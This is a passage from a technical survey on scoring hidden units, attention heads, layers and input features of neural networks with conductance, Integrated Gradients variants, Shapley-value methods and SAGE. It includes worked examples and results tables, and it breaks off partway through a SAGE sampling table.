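Conductance equals the change in output in every row. The activation of a ReLU unit is never negative, so it cannot show that the unit lowers the output. Gradient times activation uses only the slope at the input, so the score is zero if the output has levelled off and too large if the output began to rise only near the end of the line. Internal influence has the wrong sign when the unit's activation falls, because it does not account for the direction of the change.

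### Tests on image and text classifiers

Dhamdhere and colleagues then tested the measures on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They scored its 5,484 filters, each of which responds to one pattern at any position in the image. A filter's conductance is the sum of the conductances of its units.

For each of 100 images, they selected the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time and recorded the drop in the score for the predicted label. They made a similar comparison on 100 sentences with a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the effect of switching off a filter:

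| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The test favours gradient times activation because switching off one filter while the others keep their actual values is much like measuring the gradient at the input. Conductance also depends on points nearer the baseline, where the other filters have different values. The correlations are therefore weak evidence against conductance, but they do count against activation and internal influence. Internal influence correlated negatively because most of the numbers representing the words were negative, and internal influence omits the factor that would have corrected the signs.

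Switching off filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average. Three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images.

In another test, they chose filters that were important for a category and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They used four sets of five categories: dog breeds, types of boat and two random selections. There were about 30 training images and 20 test images per category. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

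| Measure used to choose the filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

This is better evidence for preferring conductance to gradient times activation, since the test does not resemble either calculation. The advantage is largest with five filters. With 20, it is only 3.4 percentage points, which is small for a test set of roughly 400 images.

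The researchers also used the full table of features and units to study how the review classifier handles negation. They looked for filters with high conductance for the words "not good" in the sentence "this is not good" and found three. Among about 4,000 other sentences, the ones with high conductance for these filters mostly contained negation or weakened praise, with some errors. Filters found in the same way for "not bad" responded more consistently to negation. Most of the network's 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

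### Comparison with DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT can also score hidden units, because its backward pass calculates a multiplier for each unit on the way to the inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues compared it with Neuron Integrated Gradients on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each convolutional layer, they selected the 10% of units that differed most from their baseline activations and reset them all to those activations. The error is the difference between the actual change in the output and the sum of the scores of the reset units:

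| Method | Error in the first layer | Error in the second layer | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |

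DeepLIFT with both rules was the most accurate, especially in the second layer, and about 37 times as fast as the 10-step version of Neuron Integrated Gradients. Better-optimized code could narrow the difference in speed. Using 100 steps instead of 10 did not reduce the error of Neuron Integrated Gradients, so the error did not come from too few steps. The efficiency property guarantees a correct prediction only when all units in the layer are reset together.

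Even a single gradient did as well as Neuron Integrated Gradients here, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this because single gradients fail when outputs saturate. Some users may still prefer Neuron Integrated Gradients to DeepLIFT, even though it is slower, because DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance.

### Hidden units follow curved paths

Integrated Gradients is a path method, meaning that it adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced it in 2017, claimed that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null-player property and implementation invariance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall when someone demands more and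 nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative.

Their counterexample uses a route that moves a feature back and forth. The resulting scores satisfy all four properties but can be negative even for a function that never falls when a feature rises. An average of direct routes, on which each feature moves in only one direction, cannot produce such scores.

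Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature receive a negative score if the output never falls as the features move towards their actual values. For smooth networks, they prove that the methods satisfying efficiency, linearity, the null-player property and this axiom are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along direct routes. The result also covers many ReLU networks under a technical condition. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients needs the same extra axiom.

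This matters for hidden units because a straight line in the input usually becomes a curved path in a hidden layer, and a unit's activation can rise and then fall along that path. Conductance is a path method along this curve, so it need not satisfy the new axiom. For example, suppose that unit a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and falls steadily back to 0 over the second half, unit b rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the whole line, and the output is a × b. Because b is smaller while a rises than while a falls, the conductance of a is ¼ − ¾ = −½. The conductance of b is ½. Unit a receives a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output and its activation is the same at the input as at the baseline.

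Lundstrom and colleagues also developed a fast way to find the units responsible for the attribution to one region of an image. It sums the rows of the conductance table for the pixels in that region. At each point on the line, the method moves only those pixels a little further, measures how much each unit changes, and multiplies that change by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit.

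They applied this to a photograph of two traffic lights, using the classifier ResNet-152. In one convolutional layer, they removed the 1% of units with the highest scores for the right-hand light. Most of the attribution moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the 1% with the highest conductance for the whole image instead scattered the attribution and lowered the confidence to 0.939. The region scores thus identified units connected with one light, although the network did not need that light for its prediction.

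They also averaged conductance over the training images to rank units for the whole model. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first preserved it better than removing units in random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. The researchers attribute this to importance being spread evenly across that layer.

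### An application to search

*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) applies Neuron Integrated Gradients to MonoBERT, a language model that predicts whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The paper uses 100 integration steps, sums each unit's scores over all words in the text, and averages the results over many examples.

Choosing a baseline was difficult because no text is obviously neutral. The researchers wanted a baseline for which the model gives "relevant" and "not relevant" similar probabilities. Replacing every word with a padding symbol reduced the average difference between the two probabilities from 1 to 0.21, whereas replacing the words with zeros reduced it only to 0.67. With a different baseline, more of the important units were in the middle layers and fewer in the last two.

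Setting the 1% of units most important for "not relevant" to zero reduced the quality of the top ten search results by 52% on MS MARCO, the model's training dataset, and by an average of 48% on five other datasets. Doing the same for "relevant" reduced quality by about 9% both on MS MARCO and on average across the other datasets, which was not statistically significant. Zeroing the same number of random units from the same layers changed quality by less than 1%. The two sets of important units hardly overlapped.

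### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study language models often compare two prompts instead of using a neutral baseline. For example, one prompt begins "The parents" and the other "The parent", and the output is the model's preference for "are" over "is". They then look for a circuit, a small set of units that produces most of this preference.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply Integrated Gradients to hidden units, but note that recent benchmarks use two variants instead:

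- **IG-inputs** moves the input along the line, averages the gradient with respect to the unit, and multiplies this average by the unit's total change.
- **IG-activations** moves the unit's activation directly from its value on one prompt to its value on the other.

IG-inputs is accurate if the unit changes at a steady rate, but otherwise it can give the wrong total. Suppose a layer's only unit is h = ReLU(x − 1), the output is h², and x moves from 0 to 2. The output rises by 1, and the unit's conductance is also 1. But h stays at 0 for the first half of the line, so the average gradient is ½, and IG-inputs gives the unit a score of ½.

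IG-activations gives the correct score of 1 in this case. If it moves one unit at a time, each unit's score equals the effect of resetting that unit, but these effects need not add up to the total change in the output. For example, with the output min(h₁, h₂), each unit receives a score of 1, although the output changes by only 1 in total.

Both *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) and *Truth Neurons* (2025) score units by moving their activations in small steps. The first paper starts from zero and measures the probability of the correct answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". It considers only feed-forward layers, while *Truth Neurons* also includes attention modules.

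The players can also be learned features. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses autoencoders for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 features in total. Only features whose activations differ between the two prompts can receive a nonzero score, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the total.

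Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether circuits can be built from ordinary units instead of learned features. They used IG-activations with ten steps to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, then set each unit outside the circuit to its average activation. Circuits made of units inside the feed-forward blocks were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the blocks' outputs with similar performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features.

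Switching to another scoring method, RelP, closed this gap. About 200 units were then enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for the given input, so it needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (2025) had already reported results similar to those of ten-step Integrated Gradients for learned features in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

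RelP and Integrated Gradients often select the same units. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and eight-step Integrated Gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 units in Pythia-1B, and both ranked all 18 units of the final circuit in their top 35. The candidates for that circuit came from RelP, so the high ranks from Integrated Gradients are stronger evidence than those from RelP.

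More steps do not always produce better circuits. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find circuits, Arora, Wu and colleagues scored the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.1. They measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's (lower is better). RelP and a method using a single ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs, 0.16 for IG-activations and 0.74 for random scores.

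In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the scores directly for this task. At each training step, their method draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts and moves the activations of the others towards their values on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After one step, the scores are on average equivalent to a form of Integrated Gradients, and further training improves them. The method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official test, where higher is better, against 1.95 for the next best entry. It also significantly outperformed carefully tuned Integrated Gradients. However, the benchmark gives most weight to large circuits. On a measure that rewards small ones, Integrated Gradients was slightly better for some types of unit, although a version of the method trained more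 often on small circuits outperformed it.

These methods optimise or approximate the effects of changing a model's parts, but a gradient alone does not establish such an effect. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends gradient scores as a first step to narrow down many candidates, because later computation can cancel a unit's influence and large changes can have different effects from small ones.

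Some researchers still use conductance itself to compare layers. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) applies it to four language models, moving the same words through every position in a short window of text. The most recent positions become more important in deeper layers, while a slight preference for the earliest positions fades. If the scores belong to the hidden state at each position, part of this trend follows from the architecture. The model predicts the next word from the last position's final hidden state, so all the credit must reach that position by the last layer. A high score there does not mean the last word mattered most, because attention has already brought in information from earlier words.

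*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) applies the same procedure to feed-forward blocks and compares the scores with brain recordings. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses the conductances of a model's blocks to help choose a vision-language model for a new task. If all information passes through each block, the blocks' total conductances are equal, so any useful difference between blocks must come from how conductance is distributed among their units.

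## Scoring neurons, attention heads and layers by removing them

Conductance measures how much a hidden unit contributes to a single prediction. To measure how much a part of a network contributes to performance on a whole dataset, one can remove that part and test the network again. In the corresponding game, the players are parts of the network, such as hidden units, attention heads or whole layers, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the parts in S are active. The network receives the complete inputs for every coalition. Its weights stay fixed, because retraining it for each coalition would take far too long.

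Any measure of performance can serve as the payoff, and several can be combined because Shapley values are linear in the payoff. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that several hospitals use. Even if the hospitals can't share patient data, each can calculate Shapley values on its own test set. Averaging these values gives the Shapley values for the model's average performance across the hospitals.

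### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou scored the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 and the 2,976 filters of a SqueezeNet that they trained to classify faces by gender. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The filter then carried no information about the current image, but its average output to the next layer stayed the same. Setting the output to zero would have changed that average.

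Their algorithm samples random orders and uses two shortcuts. For each order, it starts with the complete network and removes one filter at a time, recording the change in performance. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3. Further removals hardly change its accuracy, so the algorithm stops there and gives the remaining filters a contribution of zero for that order. This saves about 90% of the computation.

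The second shortcut concentrates the sampling on uncertain cases. The aim is only to find the 100 most important filters, so the algorithm stops sampling a filter once the confidence interval for its score lies entirely above or below the hundredth-highest score. This is called a multi-armed bandit method, after a gambler deciding which slot machine to try next. On SqueezeNet, the shortcut reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what ordinary sampling needed, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from ordinary sampling.

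The researchers used the algorithm with four kinds of payoff:

| Payoff | Filters removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3's accuracy on photographs | 10 highest-scoring | Accuracy falls from 74% to 38% |
| The same | 20 highest-scoring | Accuracy falls to 8% |
| Share of one category's images that Inception-v3 recognises | 40 highest-scoring | Sharp fall for that category, little change overall |
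| SqueezeNet's accuracy on a balanced set of faces | Those with the most negative scores | Accuracy rises from 84.9% to 91.7% |
| Success of an attack on Inception-v3 minus its normal accuracy | 16 highest-scoring | Attack success falls from almost 100% to 0.1%, accuracy from 74% to 67% |

Removing 20 random filters did not change the accuracy of Inception-v3, so the network depends heavily on a small number of filters. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers than in late ones. The filters that mattered for a single category were more often in deeper layers, and some had a recognisable function. One important filter for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells. The results for single categories are less certain because each category had only 25 images for scoring and 25 for testing.

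In the face experiment, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, while accuracy on the original type of data fell only slightly. The researchers scored the filters on half of the balanced dataset and tested the repaired network on the other half, so the improvement does not come from testing on the same faces. It may not carry over to photographs from other sources, however.

The defence against attacks is limited because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the modified network. Attacks designed for other networks also became 37% less successful on average.

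Conductance did worse in all of these experiments. Reducing Inception-v3 to random guessing required removing twice as many filters, and removing 105 filters from the face classifier raised its accuracy only to 88.7%. The two methods took about the same time on 100 machines, 21 hours for Neuron Shapley and 19 for conductance. But the tests favour Neuron Shapley, because they measure the effect of removing filters and its scores are averages of such effects. The results are good evidence that Neuron Shapley is better for repairing a network by removing filters, but weaker evidence that it better explains what the filters do.

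### Whole layers of language models

Each block in a transformer has an attention layer, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately. A skip connection adds each layer's input to its output, so one can remove a layer by passing its input on unchanged.

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi treated every attention and feed-forward layer as a player. The payoff was accuracy on six sets of questions covering reading comprehension, school science and common sense. The smallest of their three models, Llama 3 8B, has 32 blocks and therefore 64 players, which can form more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. They removed at most four layers at a time, always neighbouring ones, which by their formula leaves only 248 coalitions.

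| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three layers' share of the total score | 29.1% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Average drop in performance after removing one of these layers | 29.3% | 36.7% | 23.5% |
| Average drop after removing one other layer | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

If all layers of Llama 3 8B were equally important, any three would account for less than 5% of the total importance. In every model, the three most important layers included the first attention layer and the first feed-forward layer, and the third was also close to the input. Zhang and colleagues call these cornerstone layers. Removing one often made the Llama models' answers nearly random.

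Mixtral was less fragile and stayed above chance on five of the six tasks. Each of its feed-forward layers is a mixture of experts, made up of eight separate networks from which a router selects a few for each word. The researchers suggest that this design keeps the model from relying too much on any single layer.

The Shapley estimates and the single-layer tests are not independent evidence, because a method that never removes more than four of 64 layers scores each layer under nearly the same conditions as removing one layer at a time. The method considers only neighbouring layers, on the assumption that distant layers interact weakly. That assumption is questionable because skip connections carry the first layer's output directly to every later layer.

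### What restricted sampling changes

Suppose a model has three layers, and the payoff of a coalition of layers is its accuracy above chance. The payoff is 0.45 with all three layers, and 0.25 with layers 1 and 2 or layers 1 and 3. Every other coalition answers at random, so its payoff is 0.

Layer 1 adds 0 if it joins first, 0.25 if it joins second and 0.45 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is (0 + 0.25 + 0.45)/3 = 0.233. Layer 2 also adds 0 if it joins first. If it joins second, it adds 0.25 after layer 1 and 0 after layer 3, for an average of 0.125. If it joins last, it adds 0.20. Its Shapley value is therefore (0 + 0.125 + 0.20)/3 = 0.108, and layer 3 has the same value.

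| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.233 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.45 |
| Drop after removing only this layer | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Removing one layer at a time measures only what each layer adds when it joins last. The scores then add up to 0.85, although the total to divide is only 0.45. Layer 1 gets credit for the entire 0.45 because the other two layers add nothing without it, and those layers also get credit for parts of the same 0.45.

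Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the scores, but say that it still ranks the layers correctly. This is true if the method leaves out only positions in which no layer contributes anything. In the example, every contribution in the first position is 0, so averaging over only the other two positions would multiply every score by 1.5 and leave the ranking unchanged.

The ranking can be wrong if the omitted contributions matter. Suppose instead that layers 2 and 3 do the same job, and either one alone raises accuracy to 0.40 above chance. Layer 1 adds another 0.05 if at least one of them is present, and nothing otherwise. Removing one layer at a time gives scores of 0.05, 0 and 0, so layer 1 appears most important. But the exact Shapley values are 0.033, 0.208 and 0.208, so layer 1 is actually the least important.

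Removing up to four neighbours can reveal that two nearby layers replace each other, but not that distant layers or larger groups do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the less important layers of language models overlap in function. If so, the method gives those layers too little credit, and the true share of the top three could be well below the 29% to 37.5% in the table.

### Pruning language models

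Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights, units or layers. Researchers often measure the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, use Shapley values to decide how many weights to remove from each block. The players are the blocks, and the payoff is 1 divided by the perplexity. To score a block, they take a window of neighbouring blocks that includes it, and keep every block outside the window. With a window of five, the other four blocks can be present or absent in 16 ways, so a model with 32 blocks needs 32 × 16 = 512 coalitions instead of 2³² (about 4.3 billion).

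The scores then determine the share of weights to remove from block t:

ρₜ = ρ − aₜ + ā, with aₜ = 2λ (φₜ − φ_min) / (φ_max − φ_min).

Here ρ is the target for the whole model, φ_min and φ_max are the lowest and highest scores, and ā is the average of the aₜ. The share of weights removed is lower by 2λ for the most important block than for the least important one. For example, if the target is 70% and λ and ā are both 0.1, the most important block loses 60% of its weights and the least important loses 80%.

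An existing pruning method still selects the individual weights. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested their shares with several such methods, including SparseGPT and Wanda. Several percentages in their published table are misprints, so the changes below come from the perplexities themselves:

| Perplexity after removing 70% of the weights | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
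| Original model, nothing removed | 5.68 | 5.09 | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| SparseGPT, same share for every block | 18.42 | 13.74 | 17.87 | 14.39 |
| SparseGPT, shares from Shapley values | 15.10 (−18.0%) | 11.06 (−19.5%) | 14.84 (−17.0%) | 12.48 (−13.3%) |
| Wanda, same share for every block | 70.84 | 41.10 | 57.20 | 34.06 |
| Wanda, shares from Shapley values | 34.95 (−50.7%) | 15.92 (−61.3%) | 29.56 (−48.3%) | 20.46 (−39.9%) |

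The improvement is large, but even the best pruned models have more than twice the perplexity of the originals. When the researchers removed only half the weights, which does much less damage, the Shapley values hardly helped. With SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B's perplexity fell from 6.87 to 6.83, and OPT-2.7B's rose from 12.06 to 12.98.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) remove whole blocks in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*. They found that a block's importance changes as other blocks are removed, especially in the middle of the model. In one test, removing block 27 did the least damage, followed by block 10 and then block 11. But the best pair to remove was 10 and 11, with a perplexity of 15.43, compared with 15.45 for 27 and 10. Measuring importance again after removing block 27 still led to removing 27 and 10. The difference is tiny, so the example shows that individual rankings can miss the best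 pair, but not that this raises perplexity much.

Their method tests a limited number of coalitions, with equal numbers for each chosen size, and trains a small network to predict a coalition's payoff from the list of blocks present. The payoff is the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's, which is 1 if the pruned model is as good as the original. The researchers use the small network's predictions, which are quick to compute, to estimate Shapley values from many more coalitions, then remove the blocks with the lowest values.

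One of their comparisons was with SLEB, a method that removes redundant blocks step by step. The perplexities on the WikiText2 dataset were:

| Blocks removed | LLaMA-2-7B, Shapley | LLaMA-2-7B, SLEB | Llama 3 8B, Shapley | Llama 3 8B, SLEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.69 | 14.24 | 18.58 | 20.40 |
| 6 | 18.87 | 19.47 | 25.39 | 33.64 |
| 9 | 24.61 | 27.45 | 45.26 | 63.83 |
| 12 | 38.12 | 58.12 | 304.52 | 126.94 |

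The Shapley method usually did better. But with 12 blocks removed from Llama 3 8B, the model pruned by the Shapley method had more than twice the perplexity of the one pruned by SLEB on WikiText2, although it did better on the two other text datasets. One possible reason is that the method ranks the blocks only once, and a block may matter more or less in the final pruned model than it does on average.

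### Attention heads and their channels

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own way of selecting words to take information from. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) treats the heads of a multilingual transformer as players. A gate multiplies each head's output by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it. The payoff is the model's score on a task in one language, minus its score with every head removed, a constant that doesn't affect the Shapley values. A head with a negative value makes the model worse, on average, at the task in that language.

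*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the query, key and value channels of a single attention head as players. The head compares a query from the current word with a key from each word it can attend to, and the result determines how much attention each word receives. The values, which are unrelated to Shapley values, contain the information that the head passes on.

The researchers use two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", instead of deleting channels. Channels in the coalition keep their activations from the first prompt, and the others get theirs from the second. The payoff is how strongly the head's output points in the direction that distinguishes "Paris" from "Rome" inside the model. The three channels form only eight coalitions, so the researchers calculate the Shapley values exactly.

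They applied this to GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a bottle to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved and their roles. Heads that copy the correct name into the answer received most of their credit through the query, while heads that help the model avoid repeating "Bob" received most of theirs through the key.

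This agreement with known roles suggests that the scores capture something real about how the heads work. However, the payoff measures the direction of a head's output rather than the model's accuracy, and the analysis covers only the last word of the prompt. The scores therefore describe how a head receives its signal but don't show how much the model depends on that head.

Some researchers give attention heads SHAP values without removing any heads. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how widely each head spreads its attention while a language model answers a question. They feed these measurements into a logistic regression classifier that predicts whether the answer is correct, then calculate SHAP values for the classifier. The players are the classifier's input features, one for each head. Removing a feature changes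 the classifier's prediction, but the language model and its answer stay the same.

A head with a high SHAP value is therefore useful for predicting errors, but it does not necessarily cause them. The measurements with the largest SHAP values came mainly from the middle of the models, on average about 30% to 60% of the way through. This is consistent with the importance of early layers in Llama 3, which was measured by removing layers rather than by predicting errors.

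### Scores from broken models

Shapley values give every coalition size equal weight, and Inception-v3 breaks after losing about 10% of its filters. Roughly nine tenths of the weight in its Shapley values therefore falls on networks that cannot classify images. These networks differ so much from the trained one that it's unclear why their behaviour should help explain it. Sun, Yu and colleagues make a similar objection for language models. If only the first and last of eight blocks remain, the last block receives input that the six missing blocks should have processed. In their view, such coalitions are poor evidence of what a block normally contributes and distort its score.

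If the payoff is accuracy, adding a filter to a broken network hardly changes its performance, so the broken networks add little noise. Nearly all of a filter's score therefore comes from the cases where it is among the last 10% to be added. The score mostly reflects how much the filter helps a moderately damaged network, which may differ from what it does in the complete one.

Using the logarithm of perplexity as the payoff can make differences between broken models count for much more than differences between working ones. A rise in perplexity from 10 to 11 changes the natural logarithm by about 0.1, while a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 changes it by 2.3. If the payoff is 1/perplexity instead, the first rise lowers it by 0.0091 and the second by only 0.0009.

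One response is to sample only coalitions that still work, as Zhang and colleagues and Sun, Yu and colleagues do. Sun, Yu and colleagues compared their sliding window with another Shapley approximation for pruning LLaMA-7B. The window gave slightly lower perplexities with SparseGPT (6.83 against 6.86) and Wanda (7.06 against 7.11), and a clearer improvement with a cruder pruning method (15.98 against 17.48). These results support using the window in practice, but the resulting scores are not Shapley values of the full game. They need not satisfy efficiency, and they can miss layers that replace each other.

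Another response is to damage the network less by making the absent layers narrower instead of removing them. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which concerns storing each weight of a language model in a single bit, takes this approach. It also gives a reason to examine more than one layer at a time. Shrinking one layer changes the input to all later layers, which can amplify the error or compensate for it. If the errors from different layers were independent and added up, each layer would have the same effect in every coalition, and testing it alone would be enough.

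How a layer is removed can change its score considerably. *TACTICL* studies a 12-layer model for tabular data, which is small enough to test all 4,096 coalitions of layers and calculate exact Shapley values. It does this once with the absent layers deleted and once with each replaced by an adapter, a small network trained to imitate the layer. The scores varied greatly between the two methods and from one dataset to another. A layer that performs a simple but essential function is important if it is deleted, but less so if it is replaced by an adapter that can perform most of that function. With the best choice of layers, deleting up to three did no harm on half of the datasets, while adapters could replace up to nine in some settings. A layer's Shapley value therefore depends on what, if anything, replaces the layer, much as a feature's score depends on the baseline.

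One can also train the network to cope with missing parts. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the original, and it could lose almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, with little loss of performance. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters still destroyed its performance, so the dependence on a few filters is not only a result of testing a network under conditions absent from its training. Dropout also moved more of the scores close to zero, so the scores of a network trained this way do not explain one trained normally.

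The objection matters much less for pruning, because the pruned network is the one that will be used. One can test directly whether it works, and the scores only have to help choose what to remove. Finding out what a layer does in the complete model requires more evidence, such as similar scores under several kinds of removal.

A few methods avoid running models with parts removed by calculating the payoff from normal runs. *SHAPE* (2026) scores the experts in mixture-of-experts models by recording how often the router selects each combination of experts for a task. This frequency is the combination's payoff, which is divided equally among its experts. The paper notes that the result is not an exact Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads by the entropy of their attention patterns, a measure of how varied the patterns are.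 Each head receives its own entropy plus half of its joint effect with each other head, and the calculation ignores effects among larger groups. Both methods need little computation because they run only the complete model, but neither payoff measures performance, so an expert that the model could easily do without may score high and an essential head may score low.

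## Importance of a feature across a whole dataset

When the payoff is performance over a dataset, the players can also be the input features, and their scores measure global importance. Two other common methods give each feature a single number for the whole dataset, but the results can differ widely.

### Three ways to calculate global importance

**Average absolute SHAP** explains every prediction separately and averages the sizes of the scores:

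Aᵢ = E|φᵢ(X)|,

where φᵢ(x) is feature i's Shapley value for the prediction f(x). Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe this average and the average squared score as the two most common global summaries of SHAP. Without the absolute value, positive and negative scores would cancel across examples. In the example network with baseline (0, 0), the scores are (2, 0) at the input (2, 1) and (½, −½) at (1, 1). Over these two inputs, A₁ is 1.25 and A₂ is 0.25.

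**Shapley effects** divide the variance of the output among the features. The payoff is

v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]),

the variance of the best estimate of the output from the features in S alone. It is zero for no features and Var(f(X)) for all of them.

**SAGE**, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides the reduction in expected loss:

v(S) = E[ℓ(Y, f_∅)] − E[ℓ(Y, f_S(X_S))].

Here Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss, and f_S is the network's average output when the features outside S are absent. With no features present, the prediction f_∅ is the same for every example. The scores add up to how much lower the full network's loss is than the loss of this constant prediction.

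Another version of SAGE trains a new model for every subset of features and uses the losses of those models, which is rarely practical for large networks. It measures how useful a feature could be, whereas ordinary SAGE measures how much the existing network benefits from it. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) explains that, with squared error and conditional removal, the two versions give the same scores if the network is the best possible predictor. Those scores are the Shapley effects of the outcome, with payoff Var(E[Y | X_S]).

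### A model that uses a misleading feature

A small example separates the methods. Two independent inputs each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer is x₁, but the model predicts x₁ + x₂. With marginal removal, an absent feature contributes its average, 0. The squared-error losses are:

| Features present | Prediction | Expected loss | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
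| x₁ alone | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

The SAGE scores are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (0 − (−1)) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (−1 − 0) + ½ (0 − 1) = −1.

For a single prediction, the Shapley values are simply x₁ and x₂, and both always have size 1. The methods therefore give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP | 1 | 1 | No fixed quantity |
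| Shapley effects of the output | 1 | 1 | The variance of the output, 2 |
| SAGE | 1 | −1 | The reduction in loss, 0 |
| SAGE with retraining | 1 | 0 | The best possible reduction in loss, 1 |

All four results are correct. The first two show that x₂ influences the output as much as x₁ does. SAGE shows that this influence makes the model's predictions worse, and that the model does no better than always predicting 0. Retraining shows that x₂ contains no useful information, so there is no reason to collect it for the next model.

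A neural network can pick up such a dependence by memorising accidental patterns in its training data. Detecting this with SAGE requires examples the network has not seen, because these patterns do reduce the loss on the training data.

### How SAGE samples coalitions

SAGE estimates its scores by permutation sampling:

1. Draw an example (x, y) and a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features, so that the prediction is the network's average output, and calculate its loss.
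3. Add the next feature. Fill in the features still absent several times, run the network each time and average the outputs.
4. Calculate the loss of this average, and credit the fall in loss to the feature just added.
5. Continue until all features are present. Repeat with other examples and orders, and average each feature's credits.

In the x₁ + x₂ example, two inputs are enough to find the exact scores, because the other two are mirror images with the same losses:

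| Input | Order | Losses along the way | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
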